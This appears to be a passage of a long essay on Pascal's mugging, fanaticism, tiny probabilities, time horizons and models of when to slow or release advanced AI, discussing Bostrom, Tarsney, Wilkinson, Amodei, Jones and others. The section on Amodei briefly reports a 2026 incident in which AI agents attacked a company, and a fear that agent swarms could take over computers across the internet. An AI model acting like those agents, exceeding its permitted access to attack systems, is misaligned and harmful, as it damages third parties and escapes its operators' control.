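Yudkowsky worries that even if a threat becomes less probable as the number of victims rises, its probability may not fall fast enough to offset the larger number of victims. Under a common formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis is less probable the longer its shortest description is, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion. Adding one more arrow gives 3^^^3, a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion threes. Yudkowsky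 ended *Pascal's Mugging* without a solution that satisfied him.

Bostrom, in *Pascal's mugging* (2009), turned the story into a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. A later post, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, quotes their bargain. Pascal values his 10 livres at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days in exchange for one, so he hands over his wallet. All the amounts are finite, unlike the infinite reward in heaven in Pascal's original wager.

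Perhaps some other being is just as likely to reward Pascal for refusing, in which case the two remote possibilities cancel. Greaves treats helping the old woman across the road similarly, but in Pascal's case the two probabilities must be almost exactly equal. With 1,000 quadrillion days at stake, a difference of one in a quintillion between them is worth a day, the value of the wallet. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, explores another defence, in which a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility.

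Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of Pascal's mugging without magic. In a pub, the mugger asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint, appealing to research on existential risk and humanity's potential. If 10²⁴ future lives are at stake and the descendant believes that buying the pint raises humanity's chance of survival by just one in 10²⁴, then by the descendant's own estimate the purchase saves one life in expectation.

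Philosophers call a view fanatical if it prefers any chance, however tiny, of a large enough payoff to a certain, modest good. Maximising expected value is fanatical if there is no limit to how much value an outcome can contain.

### Recklessness, timidity or intransitivity

Avoiding fanaticism is hard without giving up something else that seems obvious. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show this in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap the ticket for one with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. Each later swap multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

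| Swaps | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.005% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 2 × 10⁻²² |

Each swap looks like a bargain, yet someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night.

A *reckless* person accepts every swap and considers the last ticket better than the first. Expected-value reasoning is reckless, since each swap makes the ticket almost ten times as valuable. A *timid* person refuses at least one swap, giving up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny loss of probability. The only other option is to approve of each swap but deny that the last ticket is better than the first. That means rejecting transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who rejects it can repeatedly accept all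 the swaps and then pay to exchange the last ticket for the first.

Hayden Wilkinson accepts recklessness in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Besides the problem with transitivity, he argues that opponents of fanaticism must either judge gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let tiny differences in probability greatly change their judgements. He adds that their choices will depend on distant events they cannot affect, and that they may have to make judgements they know they would reject if they learned more.

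These are strong objections to any complete theory that avoids fanaticism. They are less of a problem for a funder choosing between three grants, who can refuse to pay muggers without a theory that covers every possible gamble. But a funder who wants a general reason to disregard long shots needs a rule, and Wilkinson's objections apply to the two most popular ones.

### Ignoring small probabilities

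The simplest rule is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring chances below one in 10,000, roughly a healthy middle-aged man's risk of dying within a day. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends the same approach in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), but his own threshold is about one in two quadrillion. A $1 million grant with Tarsney's chance of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the $1 billion AI grant with a chance of one in 100,000 are both above Monton's threshold and below Buffon's.

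Petra Kosonen has examined several versions of this rule and found problems with each. One problem is that the result can depend on how the possibilities are divided. Someone could split a 5% risk of an AI catastrophe into a quadrillion detailed stories, each too unlikely to count, and so ignore the whole risk. To prevent this, someone applying the rule could rank outcomes from worst to best and discard only a small share of the probability at each end, however many stories it contains.

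Ignoring small probabilities also causes trouble when a choice is repeated. Suppose that each release of an AI system carries a one in 20,000 chance of disaster. A company that uses Buffon's threshold would ignore the risk every time, but after 20,000 releases the chance that at least one has ended in disaster is 63%. The company could treat the whole series as one decision, but it would then need to know how many releases there will be and whether to include its competitors' releases.

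Kosonen also argues that people who ignore small probabilities are open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but leave them worse off. This is partly because a probability can rise above the threshold as events unfold. Suppose a ticket pays out only if two unrelated events both happen, each with a chance of one in 1,000. Under Buffon's rule the ticket is worthless, so its owner would sell it for a penny. If the first event then happens, the same person would pay a great deal to get the ticket back, even though they always knew that event was possible.

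In a 2019 draft, Tarsney sketches a more principled way to decide when a donor may ignore a small probability. His rule forbids an option only if some alternative has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some. A donor who cares about all the value in the universe is already deeply uncertain about the total, and this uncertainty has to be added to each option. Once it is added, the option with the higher expected value usually meets the rule's condition when the probabilities are ordinary, so the donor has to choose it. When the probabilities are minuscule, it often doesn't, and the donor may choose either.

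Tarsney thinks that for most decisions, the probability below which maximizing expected value becomes optional is probably no higher than one in a billion and could be much lower. A grant with a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of success might therefore be optional even if it has the highest expected value. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate for AI spending, $1 million changes the risk by one in 100 million, which is probably large enough that we should choose the option with the highest expected value.

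### Putting a ceiling on value

The other popular rule keeps every probability but limits how much any outcome can count. For example, *N* lives could count as *N* × *B*/(*N* + *B*), where *B* is a ceiling of one trillion. A few hundred lives then count almost in full, and a trillion count as half a trillion. A 10⁻¹⁴ chance of saving lives is worth at most 0.01 lives, however many are at stake.

This rule is timid. If 10¹⁵ good lives are assured, they count as 99.9% of the ceiling, so additional lives can add almost nothing. Someone who follows the rule would refuse an extra 0.1% risk of losing those lives, even in exchange for a population a billion times larger.

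The ceiling also illustrates Wilkinson's point about distant events. Suppose a donor can either spend $1 million on bednets, which saves 250 lives, or take a one in 10 billion chance of saving 10¹⁴. If nobody else exists, the long shot counts as about 99 lives, so the bednets are better. If 10¹⁵ beings live in galaxies that we can never reach, the total is already close to the ceiling and both options count for far less. But the bednets' value falls by a larger proportion, which makes the long shot about 36 times as good. Whether to buy bednets would therefore depend on the number of aliens. The donor could avoid this by applying the ceiling only to the lives that their own choice affects, but then the result would depend on whether they treated a series of grants as one choice or many.

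### Is the case for AI safety Pascalian?

Many forecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe at one percent or more, which isn't tiny. Yudkowsky, who coined the term "Pascal's mugging" to illustrate a fallacy, thinks people who worry about existential risk shouldn't argue from tiny probabilities. He believes some projects have at least a moderate chance of helping and would be a better use of the money.

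But a high total risk doesn't give any one donor a high chance of reducing it. A village may face a 10% risk of flooding, yet one more sandbag may make almost no difference. Tarsney's labour-based figure of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ per $1 million is an estimate of this smaller chance, for existential risk in general. It is one 500-billionth of an assumed improvement of one percentage point. He considers the figure far too low for money spent now and says an increase of several orders of magnitude would be justified, because the first projects are usually the most productive and early work can prevent disasters throughout the period.

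Whether a probability looks tiny depends partly on how finely we divide the work. A one-point improvement is substantial, but no single grant achieves it. If every donor ignored their own small share, nobody would fund it.

Voting is the usual comparison. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that the average American voter had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If the better candidate's policies were worth $100 to each of 300 million people, a vote for that candidate had an expected benefit of $500. Few people would call someone who voted for this reason a fanatic. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, $1 million of AI spending has a similar chance of making the difference. Tarsney's lower bound is about 1/800,000 of the voter's chance.

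The comparison with voting is weaker in other ways. A voter knows that the votes together will decide the result, whereas all alignment researchers together might fail. Polls and past elections provide evidence about how close a race is, but nobody knows how much alignment research would be enough. Alignment work might also backfire, while a vote can't accidentally count for the other candidate. The benefits of a better president are large but familiar, and they don't depend on whether our descendants settle the galaxy.

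Tarsney tests how heavily a choice depends on extreme outcomes. He ranks each option's possible payoffs, trims the same small probability from the best and worst ends, and recalculates the expected values. The less he has to trim before a different option wins, the more "Pascalian" the choice is. Trimming a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ might be enough to reverse the case for reducing existential risk under pessimistic assumptions, but it might take 10⁻⁷ or more under optimistic ones.

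The result also depends on what counts as a payoff. Suppose the $1 billion AI grant with a thousand-year horizon lowers the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.099%. If the payoff is the difference the grant makes, it has a 0.001% chance of saving 100 billion lives and otherwise saves none. Trimming the top 0.00075% of outcomes then makes the grant no better than bednets. If the payoff is instead the outcome of the whole thousand years, the catastrophes are the worst cases. Trimming 0.01% from each end leaves a risk of 0.09% without the grant and 0.089% with it, so the benefit is unchanged. Bednets would be better only if someone disregarded almost the entire risk, whether it was 0.1% or 5%.

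The second way of counting seems better if altruists should care about the overall outcome, as Greaves and MacAskill argue in discussing ambiguity. Counted that way, the thousand-year case for AI safety is not Pascalian. The case that relies on 10²⁴ future lives still is, because nearly all those lives are in unlikely futures where humanity fills the galaxy. If such futures have a probability of 0.01%, trimming the top 0.01% removes them under either way of counting.

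### When the expected value is undefined

Extremely large payoffs can also leave an option with no expected value at all. The standard illustration is the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes *n* tosses, the prize is 2ⁿ/*n*, which the player wins if *n* is odd and loses if *n* is even. Since the probability of *n* tosses is 1/2ⁿ, the expected value should be

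1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The terms add up to about 0.69 in this order. Taking two negative terms after each positive one gives about 0.35, and other orders can give any total. Nothing about the game makes one order correct, so the game has no expected value.

In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that the real future may have the same problem. He considers a date, perhaps only 1,000 years from now, beyond which we have no specific evidence about what will happen. In his scenario, life then spreads to clusters so far apart that no disaster in one can reach the others. Each cluster may die out or found new ones, and the average life may be good or bad.

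If clusters reproduce exactly as fast as they die out, the chance of a future of size *v* or larger falls roughly in proportion to 1/√*v*. A future 100 times as large is then only ten times less likely, so it contributes ten times as much to the expected total. The good futures therefore add up to infinity and the bad ones to minus infinity, which leaves the expected value undefined. If clusters always died out faster than they reproduced, the total would be finite. But Wilkinson's argument needs only a non-zero probability that his model is right, because that is enough to make the overall expected value undefined. He gives the same reply to people who think that endless growth is impossible or that one disaster could strike every cluster at once.

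If he is right, simple expected-value reasoning can't rank any two actions. It can't show that saving a child is better than doing nothing, or even that two breakfast cereals with identical effects on the future are equally good. Tarsney and Wilkinson's *Longtermism in an Infinite World* raises the related problem that the mere possibility of an infinite future makes the expected total value infinite or undefined whatever we do.

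In *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, Vaden Masrani argues that we can't meaningfully talk about the expected size of the future. His reason is that there are infinitely many possible futures, since someone might shout any whole number and each number would make a different future, and that expectations over infinite sets like this one are undefined. He adds that anyone who must assign a probability to everything must also give some probability to playing the Pasadena game, which has no defined expected value, and that this leaves every other expected value undefined too.

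The argument that an expected value can't exist when there are infinitely many possibilities fails. The number of fair coin tosses needed to get heads could be any positive whole number, but its expected value is 2 because long runs of tails become unlikely quickly enough. Max Daniel and Elliott Thornley objected that Masrani's argument would also rule out probabilities for the number of guests at a party or the roll of a die. Masrani replied that probabilities are tools, and that we use one in six for a die because it works. On this view, we can reject a calculation about the next billion years because we have no data showing that it works. This demand for evidence is reasonable, but it is a different objection from the claim that the expectation doesn't exist.

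Masrani also objects that the probabilities are uncertain. Freitas-Groff (2020), in *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism*, replies that one can average over the possible values. If a probability is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion, the average is about one in two million. This uncertainty would defeat longtermism only if the probabilities were much lower in the cases where the future is very large.

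Wilkinson makes the more serious argument and considers two ways to avoid its conclusion. The first is to give each extra unit of value less weight than the last. If utility grows with the fourth root of value, a future 16 times as good counts only twice as much, and the infinite totals become finite. But someone who reasons this way would also turn down fair gambles in ordinary decisions, where the gains are much smaller.

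Wilkinson prefers to trim equal probabilities from the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, as Tarsney does, and then take the limit of the expected value of what remains as the trimmed probability approaches zero. If a future's good and bad possibilities balance exactly, its value is zero, so preventing extinction has no long-run value. Preventing extinction is beneficial if the good possibilities outweigh the bad ones, and harmful if the reverse is true.

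The method is also fanatical. In Wilkinson's model, any increase, however slight, in the chance of a future that leans towards the good is better than any finite benefit to people alive today. He suspects that every faithful extension of expected value has this implication. A donor who adopts his method to make the calculation work would have to buy Balfour's mugger a pint if doing so made a good future even slightly more likely.

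### What a thousand-year cut-off does

A cut-off removes many of these problems at once. With ten billion people per century, at most 10¹¹ lives are at stake over a thousand years, so a chance of 10⁻¹⁴ is worth 0.001 lives. The next table compares $1 million spent on bednets, which saves 250 lives, with $1 million spent on reducing existential risk:

| | 10¹¹ lives at stake | 10²⁴ lives at stake |
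|---|---|---|
| Lives saved at Tarsney's lower bound | 0.002 | 20 billion |
| Chance needed to match bednets | 1 in 400 million | 1 in 4 billion trillion |

Without the cut-off, almost any hopeful story passes the test. According to *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, a forum essay with the same title as one by Masrani, the larger total would justify spending the entire annual output of the United States to reduce existential risk by 0.0000000000005%.

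A cut-off at 1,000 years can also make expected values defined again, as a commenter called Owen points out in the discussion of Masrani's essay, provided the universe we can reach is finite. Nothing that leaves Earth can travel more than 1,000 light years within 1,000 years, which limits how much value anyone could create. The cut-off also limits Masrani's example, since nobody could finish shouting most whole numbers before the time ran out. Owen warns that discounting is less reliable, because a small chance of extraordinarily fast growth could outpace any fixed discount rate.

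How much protection the thousand-year cut-off gives depends on the assumed population. In Newberry's scenario for digital life on Earth, 10¹⁴ lives per century make 10¹⁵ over a thousand years, and the chance needed to match bednets falls by a factor of 10,000. The cut-off also doesn't stop the original mugging, because Bostrom's mugger promises to perform his magic tomorrow and could offer one happy day each to 1,000 quadrillion people by the end of the week. It does work against Balfour's mugger, because his payoff is far away.

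The main weakness of a thousand-year cutoff is that it is arbitrary. A calculation made in 2026 would include one life saved in 3025 but exclude a billion saved in 3027. Someone who thinks that suffering matters equally whenever it happens can't defend that difference. The cutoff also moves forward each year, so a funder who rejects a project in 2026 because its benefits arrive in 3027 would count them in full in 2028, without having learned anything new about the project.

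Reducing the weight gradually from one year to the next would avoid the jump. At 0.1% a year, all future years together are worth about as much as 1,000 years at full weight, and the weights of 3025 and 3027 differ by only 0.2%. But the funder would still need a reason for that rate, such as a constant risk of extinction, and would lose the guarantee that expected values are defined.

The cut-off is easier to defend as a rule of thumb for excluding payoffs that nobody can assess. A funder who uses it should check whether moving the date changes the decision. If the $1 billion AI grant reduces the risk by 0.001%, its expected value exceeds that of bednets after 250 years, so cut-offs of 500 and 2,000 years both favour the grant. If it reduces the risk by only 0.0001%, that takes 2,500 years, and an arbitrary choice between cut-offs of 1,000 and 3,000 years would decide where the money goes.

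## How the horizon changes decisions to slow or release AI

A longer horizon usually strengthens the case for caution, because a catastrophe would destroy more future value and a year's delay would lose a smaller share of it. But this assumes that people not yet born count. If only people alive today count, a longer horizon can favour releasing AI sooner, because they may gain centuries of life if advanced AI arrives before they die. Bostrom has analysed both cases in separate papers.

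### From waiting to hurrying

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than settling space quickly. Stars are burning energy that could support people, so every second before our descendants settle the nearby galaxies loses many trillions of possible lives. But if the future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses only 1% of it, and a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction loses the same amount on average. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

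Bostrom also noted that speed matters much more on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people already alive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses this view to analyze when to develop AI far more capable than people. Bostrom leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work.

Supporters of such views say that people who are never born miss nothing. The main drawback is that, if only existing people count, there would be nothing wrong with extinction in which everyone now alive lived happily to old age and nobody had children. Some versions also count people who will be born whatever we decide, but Bostrom's models leave these people out.

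### Launch now or never

In the simplest of the 2026 models, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never build it. Without it, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

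(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever *x* is below 97%. Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

The 97% is the break-even risk when the only goal is to increase the average number of years that existing people can expect to live. It is not an estimate of the actual risk. It is also not advice to launch at that risk, because the model leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer. In discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he did not mean to show that such a risk is acceptable.

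The figure also depends on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%. Counting fewer of the later years has a similar effect, as this table shows. It is arithmetic from Bostrom's assumptions, with the same chance of death in every year before a launch:

| Years counted | Expected years without superintelligence | Expected years after a successful launch | Break-even risk |
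|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 37 | 97 | 62% |
| First 1,000 | 40 | 715 | 94% |
| All | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| All, discounted at 3% a year | 18 | 33 | 44% |

Someone who counts only the living can therefore justify more risk by looking further ahead. In *Astronomical Waste*, looking further ahead justified less.

### When to launch

The next model allows waiting. Safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, but people keep dying in the meantime. If the launch happens after *t* years, the expected number of years left is

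E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40, and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The initial risk is p₀, and *r* is the rate at which it falls. The part before the plus sign is people's expected years of life before launch. The rest multiplies the chance of surviving until launch by the chance of success and by 1,400 years.

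This total is highest when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). After that, another year's deaths cost more than another year's safety research gains. The next table applies the formula:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the best launch date | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 9 years | 18 years |
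| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk is already below the level in the second column, launching at once is optimal in the model. Waits are longest when research progresses at a moderate rate, because very fast research soon brings the risk down to that level, and waiting for very slow research achieves little.

Bostrom then shows that discounting later years at 3% lengthens most waits, because the centuries gained count for less. For a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait goes from eight months to 2.6 years. Waits become shorter if life after the launch would also be much better. If the improvement is large enough, discounting shortens them too, because impatient people want the better life sooner. Few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, and allowing for this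 risk aversion makes the best plan more cautious.

A more realistic model separates the years before developers can build such a system from any pause between building it and using it widely. Researchers can learn far more once they have the system to study, so Bostrom assumes that safety progress is very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then slower. In this model, the best pause is often between a few months and a few years. If people could also control when the system arrives, it would often be better to build it sooner and then pause before using it widely, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

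Testing helps because nobody knows the true risk in advance. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time, and developers repeat the test whenever their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The best plan is then to let the test results determine when to release the system, instead of fixing a date in advance. But this works only if the people in charge are willing to wait when a system fails.

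One simplification makes the timing model's short waits too short. The model gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of waiting, whatever their age, which means about 200 million deaths in the first year. Real deaths are concentrated among the old, and Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, about 0.75% of the world's population. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, using this lower death rate reduces the risk at the best launch date from 19% to about 6%. For an initial risk of 20%, the best wait is then roughly a decade instead of eight months, even after allowing for the ageing of the people now alive. An eventual launch is still best under the model, but much of the urgency in such cases comes from the assumed death rate.

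### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that most people don't value their own lifespan above everything else. Many care about future generations, and he doubts that they would accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took that gamble, and complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He also expects readers to treat Bostrom's conclusions as policy advice, while Bostrom can always answer that he was only exploring one moral view.

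Bostrom has replied that he wouldn't endorse this view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible position, like one party in a parliament, and he says philosophers often work out what a single theory implies. He also argues that a calculation about existing people is closer to ordinary politics than his earlier work was, because governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now.

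That is probably true of government budgets, but it doesn't show that governments or voters give later generations no weight at all, and even a modest weight changes the results a lot. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. The best time to launch for existing people is after nine years, when the risk is still 32%. If they gave up a tenth of their expected remaining years for later generations, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk would fall to 16%.

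Concern for relatives makes less difference, according to Bostrom, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren may want an earlier one to save their grandparents.

Other critics say the models exaggerate how much people need superintelligence, because better medicine might extend lives without it. Bostrom agrees that this would justify longer waits. He thinks it might make sense to launch in 50 years' time if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, since most people could then expect to live that long. But he treats this scenario as a variation on the main models and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

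The models also include no outcome worse than death. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would raise the tolerable chance of misalignment. But the survivors might live under permanent oppression, which some would consider worse than death. Including such outcomes could lower the tolerable risk even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

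Finally, average life expectancy ignores how deaths are distributed. A 32% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 32% of the population give the same average. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill a third of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. Bostrom replies that people may care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, which would explain why the certain deaths seem worse. Anyone who cares about future generations has a reason to think the risk of extinction is worse, because if only a third of humanity died, the survivors could rebuild.

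### What a one-year delay has to achieve

A delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by enough to make up for the lost time. The following figures are arithmetic, not forecasts. Suppose all the value comes after advanced AI arrives, every later year is equally valuable, and the horizon is *H* years from today. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, launching now is worth (1 − p) × H. Waiting a year and cutting the risk by *c* is worth (1 − p + c) × (H − 1). The two are equal when

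c = (1 − p)/(H − 1)

The delay never has to cut the risk by more than about one percentage point with a 100-year horizon, or about 0.1 points with a 1,000-year horizon. The required cut is smaller if the initial risk is high, because launching now is then worth less. At *p* = 20%, the required cuts are 0.8 and 0.08 points.

If only people alive today count, the harm from delaying AI depends on how many of them die during the delay. If advanced AI would end all deaths, about 0.75% of the world's population would die because of a one-year delay. Allowing for a 5% chance that the launch would have failed anyway, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of failure by at least about 0.7 percentage points. This calculation overstates the case for speed, since no real technology would save everyone on the day it arrived.

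If other dangers threaten humanity while it waits to launch superintelligence, the reduction in AI risk needed to justify a delay doesn't shrink towards zero as the horizon grows. Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder that weighs the risk of launching against the background risk that builds up during the wait. By Ord's estimates, the total risk from dangers other than AI is roughly 0.07% a year. If superintelligence would remove those dangers, a year's delay has to cut AI risk by about 0.07 percentage points to be justified, even over an unlimited horizon. This rules out waiting millions of years unless the other dangers also become very small.

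### Amodei's "extra year or two"

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that slowing down could give developers "an extra year or two" before AI models reach critical levels of capability, and that using the time to improve alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Amodei's two reasons concern the near future rather than the next thousand years. One is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The other is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

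He gives no figure for the risk or for the reduction he expects. The next table shows three levels of risk, with the assumption that a two-year delay halves each one. The 20% and 0.12% are the two groups' forecasts for 2100 in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study. The column headings give the largest cut in risk that each counting method requires.

| Risk without the delay | Cut in risk | 100-year horizon (2 points) | Living people only (1.4 points) | 1,000-year horizon (0.2 points) |
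|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 points | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| 1% | 0.5 points | Don't delay | Don't delay | Delay |
| 0.12% | 0.06 points | Don't delay | Don't delay | Don't delay |

The horizon changes the decision only in the middle row. People who think the risk is as high as 20% can support a two-year slowdown for their own sake. At a risk of 0.12%, the same slowdown would need a horizon of about 3,300 years to break even, and if the other dangers are as large as Ord thinks, no horizon would be long enough.

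These figures probably overstate the harm Amodei's proposal would do. He wants to slow improvements in AI, but doctors and scientists could keep using the models they have. However, he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, many people could die because more capable models were delayed.

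His case also depends on using the time well. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because studying the models of that time to prevent the dangers of later ones was like studying bacteria to learn human psychology, but that today's models are capable enough to be worth studying. Bostrom's assumption that safety research becomes more productive once the dangerous system exists also favors a late slowdown over an early one.

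A slowdown that lets a less careful developer take the lead could raise the risk. In that case, a longer horizon makes the delay look worse, and the break-even figures no longer apply. Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire: civilian research might move to the military, companies might stockpile computing power and advance suddenly when the pause ends, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He sees fewer drawbacks if a leading company pauses on its own, because the pause would end when a competitor caught up. But he says the current lead is only a few months.

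People who want a slowdown now disagree mainly about how long it should last. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full pause but proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI self-improvement. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls this wholly inadequate and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

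Even if the waiting period delayed advanced AI by the full 14 days, it would only have to cut the risk by about 0.04 percentage points to be justified at a 100-year horizon, or 0.004 at 1,000 years. It is therefore easy to justify if it does any good. Häggström objects that it will achieve too little, and using a longer horizon doesn't address that objection.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small will take many years. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and seek an international agreement, because America's lead over China is too short for America to slow down that much alone. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

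To be worthwhile, a ten-year delay has to cut the risk by up to 11 percentage points at a 100-year horizon, by 7 or 8 if only people alive today count, and by about one at a 1,000-year horizon. Someone who expects a 5% risk could therefore accept Lifland's long slowdown at the 1,000-year horizon but not in the other two cases. Lifland believes the risk is large enough to justify the delay, so he may not need the longer horizon.

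### Calculations that need no far future

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones compares AI's dangers with its benefits in money terms. He assumes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Society chooses how long to run AI before switching it off, which ends both the growth and the danger. He also assumes that a year of life is initially worth about six times a person's annual consumption.

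Society should stop when another year's growth is no longer worth another year's risk. With these numbers, that happens when rising wealth has made a year of life worth ten times yearly consumption, because the expected loss from a 1% chance of losing that year then equals the gain from 10% more consumption.

The result depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling adds the same amount, society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise about 55-fold, with a one in three chance that everyone dies. If satisfaction levels off faster, with η = 2 in the discounting formula, society should stop after about four and a half years, when consumption would be 57% higher and the risk would have been about 4%.

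In Jones's model, people tolerate much more risk from AI if it also helps them live longer. More consumption soon adds little to a rich person's life, but an extra year of life can be as good as the one before. The tolerable risks in Bostrom's models are very high for the same reason. So for people who count only the living, the case for speed depends much more on medicine than on economic growth.

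In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones observes that the United States gave up about 4% of a year's national income during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At the usual American value of about $10 million per life saved, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's national income per head. Spread over 20 years, that could justify spending 5% of national income a year.

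That is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk, so the right budget also depends on how much the spending achieves. Jones tries many combinations of assumptions, and in most of them it is worth spending at least 1% of national income a year, even if future generations count for nothing. For the United States, that would be around $300 billion a year, about 300 times the AI grant in the earlier examples. Nobody has shown that researchers could use that much money effectively.

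Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply the cost-benefit tests that governments use for road safety and pollution. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), they suppose that spending $400 billion over ten years on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war would cut the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. If such a catastrophe would kill 330 million Americans, the spending would save 330,000 of them in expectation. At $10 million per life, the benefit is $3.3 trillion, about eight times the cost.

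The assumed cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points for $400 billion comes to 0.00025 points per $1 billion, a quarter of the effect Greaves and MacAskill assume for the AI grant. The spending still passes because it doesn't have to do more good per dollar than bednets. But like the grant, it depends on an effect that nobody has measured.

Shulman and Thornley prefer a normal cost-benefit test partly for democratic reasons. It limits spending to what the benefits to present citizens are worth, whereas a calculation over millions of years could justify extreme sacrifices that voters would reject. Most of the spending longtermists want would pass the test. The exceptions include refuges that would let a few thousand people survive and rebuild, because these save hardly any of the taxpayers who fund them. Shulman and Thornley think citizens might still be willing to pay a modest amount for such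 projects out of concern for humanity's future.

### Could impartial reasoning favour replacing humanity?

In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay in AI Frontiers, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that people at AI companies who want to maximise total well-being might accept a risk of human extinction in return for a universe full of happy AI systems. He is criticising total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being and gives no preference to humans.

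The theoretical part of the charge is sound. In Newberry's scenario for digital life on Earth, 10¹⁵ digital lives would exist over a thousand years, compared with 10¹¹ human ones. Suppose a plan has a 1% chance of producing those digital lives and a 99% chance of leaving nobody alive. If digital and human lives count equally, the plan's expected value is 10¹³ lives, 100 times that of guaranteed human survival for a thousand years. Expected-value reasoning can therefore favour a plan that would probably leave nobody alive, even with a thousand-year cut-off.

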